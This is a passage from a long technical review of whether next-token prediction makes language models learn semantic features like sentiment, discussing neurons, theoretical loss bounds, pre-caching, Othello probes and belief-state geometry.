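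About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 MLP neurons were enough to preserve almost all of its preference for the correct verb, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. When Arora and colleagues used the coordinates of the MLP's output instead of neurons, they needed about 100 times as many. The neurons did about as well as features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set.

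Arora and colleagues asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found a single neuron in layer 23 that is active when the model is about to name a state capital. For most of the questions, rescaling this neuron's activation could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

These tasks concern grammar and geography, so they don't show that a few neurons control sentiment. Tigges and colleagues examined which of GPT-2's MLP neurons write to the sentiment direction, and found that a small number are aligned with it far more strongly than the rest. Among these, one is active at "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Another is active at negative words after "didn't" or "doesn't", a third at "but" after "not bad", and a fourth at words like "however" when they follow something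 negative.

Tigges and colleagues traced the "hesitate" neuron back through the network. In layer 1, a head attends from "hesitate" to the word before it if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". A layer 2 neuron that responds to words such as "not" and "don't" then behaves differently in the two cases, which affects the "hesitate" neuron in layer 3. This is plausibly part of how the model reverses the sentiment of a negated word, but it is a single example, and they describe their evidence as anecdotal.

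Each of these neurons handles one kind of phrase and contributes to a direction that many other components also write to, unlike the neuron in the 2017 LSTM, whose value follows the tone of a whole review. Ablating one would probably affect a few phrasings but not most reviews. The findings of Arora and colleagues make it more likely that the important neurons number in the hundreds rather than the hundreds of thousands, but they don't suggest that there is only one.

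## Does accurate prediction guarantee that a semantic feature is present?

Experiments on GPT-2, Pythia or the 2017 network give evidence only about those models. The claim that accurate prediction requires a semantic feature covers every model that predicts well enough, including models nobody has built, so only a proof could establish it. Researchers have proved several related results, but a guarantee about the probabilities a model outputs is much weaker than one about the vectors inside it.

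### Classifying a review by completing it

In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) first consider what perfect next-word probabilities would reveal. A reviewer who liked a film is more likely to end with ":)" than ":(", so anyone who knew the true probabilities of the two could classify the review by comparing them. But both probabilities would be tiny, because the next word is far more likely to be something like "The". Adding the prompt "This movie is" after the review makes words such as "good" and "boring" likely, and their probabilities are easier to compare.

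Each comparison is a weighted sum of next-word probabilities. For the two emoticons, the weight is 1 for ":)", −1 for ":(", and 0 for every other word. Saunshi and colleagues call a classification task (τ, B)-natural if some weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities, with no weight larger than B in absolute value, solves it with an average classification loss of at most τ.

They allow several kinds of classification loss, including hinge loss. A favourable review should score at least 1 and an unfavourable one at most −1, and the hinge loss is the amount by which the score falls short. A misclassified review has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate. Setting every weight to zero gives a hinge loss of exactly 1, so a guaranteed upper bound of 1 or more is worthless.

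In an invented example, half of all reviews are favourable. After a favourable review and the prompt "This movie is", the next word is a praising adjective with probability 0.18 and a critical one with probability 0.02. After an unfavourable review, the two probabilities are swapped. The other 0.80 goes to words like "a" and "very" in both cases. If praising adjectives have a weight of 6.25, critical ones −6.25 and all other words 0, favourable reviews score 6.25 × (0.18 − 0.02) = 1 and unfavourable ones score −1. The hinge loss is zero, so the task is (0, 6.25)-natural.

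### The bound and what it requires

A real model only approximates the true probabilities. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of the model's own probabilities can still solve the task, with

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

Here ε is the model's excess loss, which is its prediction loss minus the lowest possible loss, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The number γ reflects how much of the training text resembles the task. It is 1 if the task's contexts have the same distribution as the training text, and 0.001 if they make up a thousandth of it.

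The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far a model's probabilities can be from the true ones when the excess loss is small. Since no weight exceeds B, the weighted sum can't be far off either. The bound divides by γ because the proof assumes the worst case, in which all the model's excess loss falls on the task's texts.

Suppose first that γ is 1. If the model's excess loss in the invented example is 0.001 bits, the bound is 0.23, so some weighted sum of the model's output probabilities misclassifies at most 23% of reviews. An excess of 0.0001 bits lowers the maximum to 7%. Above about 0.018 bits, the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the error rate.

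The bound is conservative. A model that ignores sentiment does best by giving praising and critical adjectives a probability of 0.10 each, which leaves an excess loss of 0.106 bits. Any model with a smaller excess loss must produce outputs that carry some information about sentiment, even if the bound doesn't apply to it. So the necessity claim is true in this example, where predicting "well enough" means having an excess loss below 0.106 bits.

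A low average loss doesn't show that a model tracks sentiment when reviews are only a small part of the training text. If one context in a thousand is a review followed by this prompt, a model can ignore sentiment in all of them and have an average excess of only 0.0001 bits per token. Nobody knows the entropy of natural text nearly that precisely, so we can't detect such a small excess from the average loss. Saunshi and colleagues point out that a model's errors may be spread more evenly than the worst case assumes. They prove a better bound for this case, but it depends on where the model makes its errors.

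The guarantee also requires the task to be natural. B is roughly one divided by the total probability of the words that indicate the label, so the bound is weak when those words are rare. Prompts may help because they make those words more likely. τ is small only if the text leaves little doubt about the label.

Saunshi and colleagues tested the basic idea on a small GPT-2 model. A classifier using the model's probabilities for about 30 relevant words identified the sentiment of treebank sentences with 82.6% accuracy, or 85.4% with an added prompt. With only one or two words per class and no prompt, accuracy was still 78.7%. The model's outputs therefore reveal sentiment, and the probabilities of a few words are enough to recover most of it.

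Their main bound applies to any language model, including one that only counts phrases and has no internal vectors, so we can't infer from the bound what a neural network represents internally.

### Keeping the tone for fifty tokens

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) extends the guarantee from single words to passages. It uses a distinguisher, a program that reads the text so far and the next *k* tokens, then outputs yes or no. The distinguisher's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's continuations and how often it does so for real ones.

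For example, a distinguisher could output yes when the next 50 tokens contradict the tone of the review so far. If this happens in 5% of real continuations and 15% of the model's, the distinguisher's advantage is 0.1.

Cao and Vempala prove that such an advantage can always be used to lower prediction loss. In this example, we would multiply the probability of every contradictory continuation by e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. Doing this for successive blocks of text lowers the loss by at least *a*²/4*k* nats per token, where *a* is the advantage. In this example, the loss falls by at least 0.00005 nats per token.

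A somewhat larger recurrent network can perform this correction itself. So if a network has the lowest loss possible for its size, and the best slightly larger network is hardly any better, no small distinguisher can have a noticeable advantage against it. Cao and Vempala show that training at two sizes is enough to find such a network with probability at least 0.9. The required network size doesn't depend on document length, although the computation per token can grow exponentially with *k*.

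This is the strongest theoretical support for the idea that next-token prediction teaches a model about whole passages. The guarantee covers every property that a small recurrent network can check. That includes sentiment, even if nobody specifies it in advance, because simple classifiers can check the tone of a review. But the guarantee assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, and ordinary training may not. A real network could easily miss an improvement of 0.00005 nats. The proof also covers recurrent networks rather than transformers, and its guarantee applies only to the text the model writes.

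Some properties are too hard to compute even if they would help prediction. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text containing "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A model of limited size will fail on large enough numbers of this kind, assuming that factoring is as hard as mathematicians believe. Sentiment doesn't have this problem, but other hidden properties of a text might.

### What the final vector must contain

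The last step of the network connects its internal vectors to its outputs. Most neural language models use a softmax to turn a final vector into probabilities. The model has an output vector for every token. To score a token, it multiplies the final vector and that token's output vector coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

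The logit difference between "good" and "bad" is the score of "good" minus the score of "bad". This is a weighted sum of the final vector's coordinates, where the weights are the output vector of "good" minus the output vector of "bad". These weights define a direction. If a model gives "good" a higher probability than "bad" after every favourable review and a lower one after every unfavourable review, this direction must separate the two groups of reviews.

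When the next word should be an opinion word, a softmax model that gets these comparisons right must have a linear sentiment direction in its final layer, because it computes each word's score as a linear function of the final vector.

Saunshi and colleagues instead averaged the output vectors of all words, weighted by the model's probabilities, and proved a similar bound for this average. If the output vectors are distributed roughly like random draws from a bell curve, the average is a linear function of the final vector, so the bound also applies to the final vector. In GPT-2 this linear relationship held only weakly. The best linear fit left 28% of the average's squared length unexplained on treebank sentences and 18% on IMDB reviews.

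The final vector also classified treebank sentences more accurately than the average did (87.5% against 83.3%). The theory therefore doesn't account for everything a probe can read from the final vector, as Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Equal probabilities, equivalent vectors

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) gives a stronger result for models whose outputs match exactly. Suppose two softmax models have final vectors with the same number of dimensions, and their probabilities match for every token in every context. If their vectors are varied enough, an invertible linear map converts one model's final vectors into the other's. A linear probe can therefore read the same properties from either model's final vectors.

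"Varied enough" means that the set of final vectors and the set of output vectors, measured relative to a reference vector, each span the full space. This requires more tokens than coordinates. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and vectors with at most a few thousand coordinates, so it should easily meet the condition. The 2017 network can't meet it, because it has 4,096 units and only 256 possible bytes. Much of its hidden state has no effect on the next byte's probabilities, and the theorem doesn't constrain that part.

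Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't determine whether a feature sits in a single neuron. The standard argument, given in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026), is that applying any invertible linear map to all the final vectors and a compensating map to the output vectors leaves every score unchanged. A suitable map could therefore spread a single sentiment neuron over hundreds of coordinates without changing any prediction.

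### A tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference inside

Real models never assign exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that even when two models' probabilities are nearly equal, their final vectors can be far from linearly equivalent. They measure the difference in probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the expected extra loss from using one model's probabilities to predict text generated by the other. The result holds for any nonzero limit on this divergence, however small.

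A small version of their construction shows what this could mean for sentiment. Suppose a language has three praising words ("good", "great", "superb") and three critical ones ("bad", "awful", "dire"), and each context allows exactly one of them. The final vectors and output vectors have two coordinates. The six output vectors have length 20 and are evenly spaced around a circle. The final vector for each context has length 1 and points in the same direction as the correct word's output vector.

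Model P puts the three praising words next to each other on the circle. Model Q alternates praising and critical words. In both models, the correct word scores 20, its two neighbours score 10 each, and the rest score below zero. Both give the correct word a probability of about 0.9999, with a loss of 0.00013 bits.

A straight line separates the contexts for praise from the contexts for criticism in model P, but no straight line can in model Q because the two groups form interlocking triangles. Making the output vectors longer brings the loss as close to zero as we like without moving the final vectors.

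Sentiment is still present in model Q's outputs, since we can add up the probabilities of "good", "great" and "superb". A direction still separates "good" from "bad", but no single direction separates praise in general from criticism in general.

Both models give the wrong words small probabilities and differ only in which of those words they rank highest. KL divergence gives these differences almost no weight. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance that reflects differences in the logarithms of small probabilities, and they prove that two models close by this measure must have similar vectors. But next-token training minimises a loss equivalent to KL divergence, so low loss alone doesn't guarantee that two models are close in this sense.

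The problem also appeared in their experiments with trained networks. Some image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, had similarly good accuracy but quite different representations. On synthetic data, wider networks tended to have more similar representations. Neither experiment used language models, so we don't know how large the effect is in them.

Model Q also depends on each context in the example allowing only one word, which is unrealistic. Suppose that after a favourable context the three praising words each have probability 0.3, and the three critical words share the remaining 0.1. To match these probabilities, model Q would have to give "good", "great" and "superb" the same score. But their output vectors point in three evenly spaced directions and sum to zero, so equal scores must all be zero. Model Q does best by giving all six words the same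 probability, which leaves an excess loss of 0.53 bits. Grouping the praising words together lowers the loss.

This weakens the objection from model Q. In natural text, many words of the same tone could follow "This movie is". A model that predicts all of them accurately has to raise their scores together, so it needs a direction that does this. The requirement is weaker where the next word is nearly certain.

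### Similar contexts, similar word vectors

Wang proves a related guarantee about the output vectors. By Bayes' rule, a model that estimates how likely each word is in each context also contains an estimate of how likely each context is given the word. So if the model predicts accurately, the distance between two words' output vectors reflects how different the words' contexts are.

Wang measures the difference between contexts with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for words that appear in the same contexts and 1 for words that never share one. If prediction is perfect and a further condition rules out nearly flat directions in the vector space, words with identical contexts have identical vectors. "Good" and "awful" have different vectors if the contexts are long enough to reveal tone. This is consistent with the failure of older methods, whose narrow windows made the contexts of such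 words look alike.

When prediction is imperfect, the guarantee has an error term of √(ε/*p*), where ε is again the excess loss and *p* is the frequency of the rarer word. If that word makes up one token in 10,000, the average excess must be at most 0.000001 nats per token to keep the error term below 0.1. As with Saunshi and colleagues' bound, the average loss must be very close to its minimum to guarantee anything about a small part of the text.

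Trained networks can do much better than the theorem guarantees. Wang trained small transformers on an artificial language of 48 words in 16 groups of synonyms, using 500,000 examples and no information about the groups. The distances between the groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true differences between their contexts. The lowest excess loss among the reported architectures was about 0.074 nats, which gives an error term of 1.9 for a word of average frequency. Hellinger distances never exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case, and something other than low loss must have helped to organise the vectors.

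This theorem covers the vectors for individual words, whereas a review's sentiment would have to be in the vector for a context. Wang also proves that a linear probe can classify the context vectors, but only under many further conditions. For example, words that favour the same class must occur in similar contexts, and the class must largely agree with the evidence from plausible next words. These conditions are reasonable for some sentiment tasks, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee them.

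### Semantic structure that appears and then fades

Long contexts rarely repeat. A training corpus may contain a particular 500-word opening only once, with one next word, even though many others could have followed. The training text therefore looks like the language of model Q, in which each context has one correct next word.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied what happens to semantic structure in this situation in *Structure Before Collapse*. Earlier theory predicts that a network trained for long enough will reach neural collapse. All examples with the same label then have the same final vector, and the vectors for different labels are equally far apart. The vector for "red circle" would be no closer to the one for "red square" than to the one for "blue star".

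Their simplest artificial language has two colours and four shapes, which combine into eight labels. Each of the 800 examples consists of an identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a variant such as "small circle", from which the network has to predict the label, in this case "red circle". Each label belongs to only one colour and one shape, so the labels don't show the network that two red things have something in common.

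Zhao and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes and compared their final vectors with two patterns. In the semantic pattern, the similarity between two examples' vectors depends on how many attributes the examples share. In the collapsed pattern, it depends only on whether they have the same label. After 30 passes through the data, the largest model's vectors resembled the semantic pattern. By 10,000 passes, they had moved towards the collapsed pattern. The shift was clearest in larger models.

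This result suggests that better prediction does not always mean better semantic organisation. If two labels are equally far from all the others, placing related labels close together does not lower the network's training loss. The early structure must therefore come from how the network learns rather than from what the lowest training loss requires.

But the colour information may still be present. In a fully collapsed network, the eight label vectors are the corners of a seven-dimensional version of a triangle, so a linear probe could perfectly separate the four red labels from the four blue ones. It could also separate any four labels chosen at random from the rest, so colour can still be read from the vectors, but their arrangement no longer distinguishes it from an arbitrary grouping. The difference between dark red and light red would disappear from the final vector, because it doesn't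 affect the label.

Large language models also probably don't go this far. They usually don't train on the same data thousands of times, and a model with more tokens than coordinates can't place them all equally far apart. Zhao and colleagues trained their networks to make only one prediction per example, while a language model predicts at every position. They also found that semantic structure could remain visible in earlier layers after it had weakened in the last one.

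A network that memorises its training text can have a very low loss on that text and still predict new text badly. "Well enough" should refer to new text, where the network has to spread its probabilities over all the plausible next words, including those that didn't follow the training example. The claim that accurate prediction requires a semantic feature is therefore safer for loss on new text than for training loss.

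### The same loss with better or worse features

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, tested whether the remaining freedom matters in practice. They generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train networks until the loss was close to it. Some of the text came from a random grammar whose hidden symbols stand for properties such as sentiment and syntax, and some came from Meta's OPT, restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. Most of their networks were transformers that predict a missing word from the words on both sides, so the results apply less directly to next-token prediction.

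Liu and colleagues found that networks with almost the same loss differed in how well they performed on other tasks. Larger networks did better than smaller ones, and further training improved networks even after their loss had stopped falling. The researchers also trained networks with an extra objective designed to make them worse at the other tasks without changing the prediction loss, and these networks did worse than ordinary ones. The differences appeared with linear probes as well as when the whole network was retrained, so they weren't just due to how well the networks adapt.

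Zhao and colleagues found that longer training weakened semantic structure, but Liu and colleagues found that it helped. The difference may come from the data. Liu and colleagues could generate unlimited text in which many words were plausible, while Zhao and colleagues trained repeatedly on 800 examples with one answer each.

Liu and colleagues considered a "look-up table" model whose internal representation is the list of correct probabilities for the missing word. A large enough transformer could implement this model and achieve the lowest possible loss. Linear probes did better on the features of trained networks than on this list, so the trained networks had made some properties easier to read than perfect prediction requires.

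Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training procedure. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that random variation between batches of training text steers a network towards flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In their experiments, flatter networks also tended to do better on the other tasks. This helps explain why training often produces useful features, but it only partly supports the incentive claim, because the preference for these features doesn't come from lower prediction loss.

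*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations, in which a network handles one underlying idea with several redundant pieces that interfere with unrelated behaviour. A language model might then have separate sentiment mechanisms for film reviews and restaurant reviews instead of one shared score, and low loss alone wouldn't rule this out.

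### Which version of the necessity claim survives

The claim that accurate prediction guarantees a semantic feature is strongest for information in the model's outputs. If sentiment changes the probabilities of upcoming words, and a model's probabilities are close enough to the true ones, then they must contain information about sentiment. They have to be close on the texts where sentiment matters, because a model can ignore sentiment in those texts and still have a very low average loss.

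The information must also be somewhere inside the network, since the network computes its outputs from its internal vectors. But a transformer that rereads the text needs the information only by the time it makes the relevant prediction.

Accurate prediction guarantees a linear direction in a narrower set of cases. The direction must exist in the final layer of a softmax model that correctly ranks a praising word against a critical one after each review. A direction that covers praise in general is guaranteed only if the text also leaves a choice between several words of the same tone and the model predicts that choice accurately. These guarantees don't cover the middle layers, where Tigges and colleagues' directions transferred best, or the commas where they found stored sentiment.

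Sentiment does not have to be in a single neuron, because an invertible linear map can spread any neuron's value over many coordinates without changing the loss.

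## Why do models compute features that the next token does not need?

In the gala stories, knowing whether John likes parties doesn't help a model predict the "and" that follows "John hates parties,". But Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8b stored his attitude at the comma. Training scores a model only on its predictions of the next token, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to do this.

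Punctuation can hold other information too. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that set GPT-2's activations to zero at almost every token of a question-answering prompt. In layers 7 to 11, performance stayed high as long as the full stops and question marks kept their activations. Zeroing only those marks ruined performance. The effect was less consistent in other models. In Gemma, for example, punctuation was sufficient in three layers, but it was not both sufficient and necessary in any layer.

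*LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from prompts lowers scores, especially on a test that hides facts in long stretches of irrelevant text. This result is weaker evidence that punctuation stores context, because the deletions also make the grammar harder to follow.

### How training can reach a comma

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight rose slightly. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the gradient into three parts, according to how it relates to the residual stream at one chosen position and layer. Take the comma as that position:

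- **Direct learning** comes from the token right after the comma. If sentiment at the comma improves that prediction, training strengthens it.
- **Pre-caching** comes from later tokens. Later positions can attend to the comma, so an error twenty tokens later can change what the network stores there.
- **Circuit sharing** happens because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If it learns to gather sentiment at "is" in "This movie is", the same weights may also gather sentiment at the comma, even if nothing ever reads it.

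To state this formally, let L_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let L be the sum of these losses. Let r be the vector at the chosen position i and layer. Now define L_j* as a loss with the same value as L_j, but whose gradient treats r as a constant. Its gradient therefore leaves out every effect that the weights have through r. The three parts are:

- direct: ∇L_i − ∇L_i*
- pre-cached: the sum of ∇L_j − ∇L_j* over all later positions j
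- shared: the sum of ∇L_j* over all positions j

The parts add up to the whole gradient, ∇L. This is true of any transformer that reads from left to right, so experiments are needed only to measure the size of each part.

### A comma with one weight

Suppose a review's sentiment *s* is 1 or −1. The word after a comma in the review doesn't depend on *s*, but a later prediction should equal *s*. The network stores *v* × *s* at the comma, computes *w* × *s* at the later position, and predicts their sum, so the squared error is (1 − *v* − *w*)². The weights *v* and *w* both start at zero.

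In a transformer, *v* and *w* are the same weight. The gradient at the start is −4, with 0 from direct learning, −2 from pre-caching and −2 from circuit sharing.

We can block pre-caching with myopic training, a method that Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* Later positions can still read what the comma holds, but their errors no longer adjust how the network computed it. To block circuit sharing, Rofin and colleagues give the network separate weights for earlier and later positions. Here is where small training steps lead in each case:

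| Training | Comma weight *v* | Later weight *w* | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Myopic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Separate weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Separate weights and myopic | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The comma stops carrying sentiment only when we block both mechanisms. The final error is zero in every row, so accurate prediction doesn't require the comma to carry sentiment, and whether it does depends on how we train the network.

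### When only later tokens need a feature

Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless at a position if a model can predict the next token optimally without computing it. They first studied such features in two artificial tasks, using two-layer transformers.

In the Majority task, a text begins with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the next ten tokens all repeat whichever was most frequent. During the random part, knowing which token has been most frequent so far doesn't help the network predict the next one, but a probe could still read that token from the network. The probe did worst when Rofin and colleagues blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing, and much better when they allowed either one.

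Conditioned Majority is harder. The second half repeats the token that most often followed "A" in the first half. In the natural two-layer solution, the first layer marks every token that comes right after an "A", and the second counts the marked tokens. A mark doesn't help predict the next token at any position, so the next-token loss never directly trains the network to compute marks, and there is no directly learned circuit for other positions to share. Ordinary networks reached at least 99% accuracy, while myopic ones reached 76%.

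Wu and colleagues tested whether a network would compute information that it would probably never use. At each position, their network received a random number *x* and usually had to output that number. With probability *p*, it instead had to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a small network, but it can compute each one when the number arrives and add them up later.

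Probes showed that ordinary networks did this. With *p* at 0.01, a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, but the ordinary network still reached a loss of 0.096 on the paper's scale, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero.

Sentiment at a comma is similar in that many reviews contain no later point where it is used. But Wu and colleagues designed their task so that the network couldn't easily do the computation later. A transformer can probably estimate sentiment from a few earlier opinion words when needed, which reduces the training pressure to compute it in advance.

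### Othello squares that don't affect the next move

In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board. Researchers train transformers on lists of moves alone and test whether the models track where the tiles are. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report matching seven language models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. They consider this strong evidence that the models learn the board's layout.

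Vafa, Chang and colleagues are less convinced in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on 100 tiny datasets, each giving every board a random label of 0 or 1, and checked how it labelled other sequences of moves. If the transformer generalises by board, sequences that lead to different boards should often get different labels.

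The transformer tended to treat two boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.625 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, but only 0.458 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored higher at distinguishing boards overall (0.843 against 0.624). Training on move prediction had apparently made the network less sensitive to some differences between boards.

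The network had kept information about the rest of the board, though. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to say which colour had more tiles, it reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained transformer. When they fine-tuned another of their models to draw the board, it often got tiles wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged.

Rofin and colleagues explain this pattern with their three sources of training signal. They count an occupied square as useful if flipping its tile's colour would change the legal moves. A tile that doesn't matter now may matter several moves later, so pre-caching can still favour tracking it. Circuit sharing can also favour tracking it, because the model uses the same weights to track that square in other games and at other points where it does matter.

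They tested this by training a six-layer transformer and finding each square's direction with a probe. Then they repeated the training run exactly, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. At each step, they calculated how far each part of the gradient moved the value along that direction towards its value in the finished network. They measured the distance as half the squared difference between the two values, and added up each part's contribution over the whole run. These are the 95% confidence intervals, where a positive number means that the part helped to build the feature:

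| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

Direct learning clearly helps the network learn useful squares but has no detectable effect on useless ones. The network still learns the useless squares, mostly through circuit sharing, but probes read them less accurately at every layer. This fits Yuan and Søgaard's results as well as those of Vafa and colleagues, since the network's representation of the board can be readable as a whole but less reliable for squares that don't affect the next move.

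The intervals come from one training run and only the 16 central squares, and the results varied a lot across the game. Myopic training also made the board harder to read, but the myopic network was worse at predicting moves too, so part of the effect could reflect poorer learning in general.

Vafa and colleagues found a more extreme gap between prediction and understanding in a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But when they fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, its answers fitted a different nonsensical formula in each of five samples of solar systems. Given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, a simple method recovered Newton's law from the same amount of data. A network evidently doesn't need a usable form of Newton's law to predict the next position on an orbit, and neither pre-caching nor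 circuit sharing guarantees that it will learn one.

### How much does pre-caching matter in real text?

Wu and colleagues contrast pre-caching with "breadcrumbs", which are features that the network computes because they help predict the next token, but that are also useful at later positions. If breadcrumbs supply nearly everything needed at later positions, myopic training should barely raise the loss.

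"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" reports results for GPT-2 small trained from scratch on web passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 nats per token with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context. This suggests that, in a model of this size, most of that benefit comes from breadcrumbs, features that help predict the next token and are also useful for later ones.

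The gap grew with model size when they repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. But they started from already trained models instead of training new ones, so myopic training had to undo any pre-caching the models already relied on. This may be harder in larger models.

Rofin and colleagues found a gap six times as large as GPT-2's in four-layer transformers trained on simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 nats per token, an increase of about 1.1 bits. They conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching. Model size can't explain the larger gap, because their networks were far smaller than GPT-2. The different text may be part of the reason, and so may the short training run of 1,000 steps, if myopic networks learn more slowly.

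Probes decoded syntactic features (parts of speech and grammatical roles) about as well from myopic networks as from ordinary ones, and direct learning contributed more to these features than pre-caching did. This makes sense because the next word usually depends on the grammar of the current one.

The exception was a feature that measured how far into the original story a token came. Each training example started at a random point in a story, so the network had to infer the token's position from the content. In the two middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to this feature than direct learning did. Of the features Rofin and colleagues tested in text, this one seems closest to a review's sentiment, because it also describes a whole passage rather than a single word.

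### Immediate and delayed effects in Gemma 2

Repeating the training of a large model is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues used a rougher method on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They took about 14,600 features from a sparse autoencoder and removed each one at a token where it was strongly active. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence. For a feature with direction *w*, they define

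Q(*w*) = total change in predictions of later tokens / change in prediction of the next token.

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and later predictions by a total of 0.06, Q is 3. A high Q suggests pre-caching, and a low Q suggests direct learning. The lowest Q was 0.002, for a feature related to HTML and CSS code, and the highest was about 13,700, for one related to definitions in computer programs. Features related to code, mathematics and text structure were especially common at both extremes.

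A feature automatically labeled "colons or punctuation marks" has one of the ten highest values, 757. Removing the feature hardly affects the next token but does affect later ones, as we'd expect of a summary stored at punctuation. However, the label describes only where the feature is active, not what information it carries.

When the next token is almost certain, removing any feature barely changes that token's probability, so Q can be huge even if the later effects are modest. A sentiment feature at the comma in "John hates parties, and" would probably have a high Q for this reason alone. Q also describes the finished model, so it is only indirect evidence of how training produced the feature.

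Rofin and colleagues also found that features with a higher Q contributed less to look-ahead, the ability to predict tokens beyond the next one from a model's current activations. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, then checked which feature directions the maps used. The result is the opposite of what we might expect if models prepare for later tokens.

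They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence that successful look-ahead alone doesn't show that a model is planning. It is weaker evidence about sentiment, because the general tone may not help a linear map much in guessing a specific word. If a review is hostile, "awful" is more likely to appear somewhere later, but the hostility isn't enough to predict which word comes five tokens from now.

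### Would myopic training remove sentiment from commas?

Tigges and colleagues' patching experiments show that later positions use the sentiment stored at commas. They don't show why the model learned to store it there, because later positions could also use a feature learned for predicting the immediate next token (a breadcrumb) or a by-product of circuit sharing.

If pre-caching is responsible, myopic training should weaken the sentiment information at commas. Apparently nobody has published a test of this prediction. Wu and colleagues measured loss and benchmark scores in their language models, while Rofin and colleagues tested grammar and position in the story.

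The test would need to compare positions within each model, because myopic models predict worse overall and might represent sentiment less well everywhere. A researcher could measure how well a probe detects sentiment at commas and just before opinion words. Direct learning should preserve sentiment just before opinion words, so if myopic training weakened it mainly at commas, pre-caching would be the likely cause. Repeating the patching would show whether later predictions also relied less on the commas.

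Sentiment could persist at commas for two other reasons. The first is circuit sharing, as in the example with one weight. Separate weights for early and late positions wouldn't rule this out, because commas occur throughout a text, so the researcher would have to give commas their own weights. The second is direct learning, since the tone of an ordinary review sometimes affects the word after a comma, for instance whether "but" is more likely than "and".

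Pre-caching sentiment at a comma lowers the loss on later words, so next-token prediction gives the model an incentive to store it there. But if sentiment appears at the comma only because of circuit sharing, it may not lower the loss at all. The incentive would then be to compute sentiment before opinion words, and its presence at commas would be a side effect.

Pythia-2.8b would be convenient for a first test because it can do the gala task and Wu and colleagues have already trained a myopic version of it. But they started from the finished model, which already stored sentiment at commas. If the myopic version still stored sentiment there, the most likely explanation might be that the extra training was too short to remove it.

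## Which other semantic features have language models learned from prediction?

The argument that tracking sentiment helps a model predict text also applies to other hidden facts that affect how a text continues, such as a customer's anger, a source's reliability or a robot's position in a program. Some of these are easier to study than sentiment because, in artificial text, researchers know the hidden fact exactly and can calculate the best possible predictions.

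### Beliefs about a hidden state

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. A predictor receives only the tokens, so it does best by updating its probabilities for the hidden states with Bayes' rule, like the tracking predictor in the review with ten opinion words. These probabilities make up the belief state. Unlike the review's sentiment, the hidden state changes with each token.

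Their simplest example repeats a cycle of three digits: a 0, a 1 and a random digit. A predictor that starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle should have these beliefs about the next digit:

| Text so far | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
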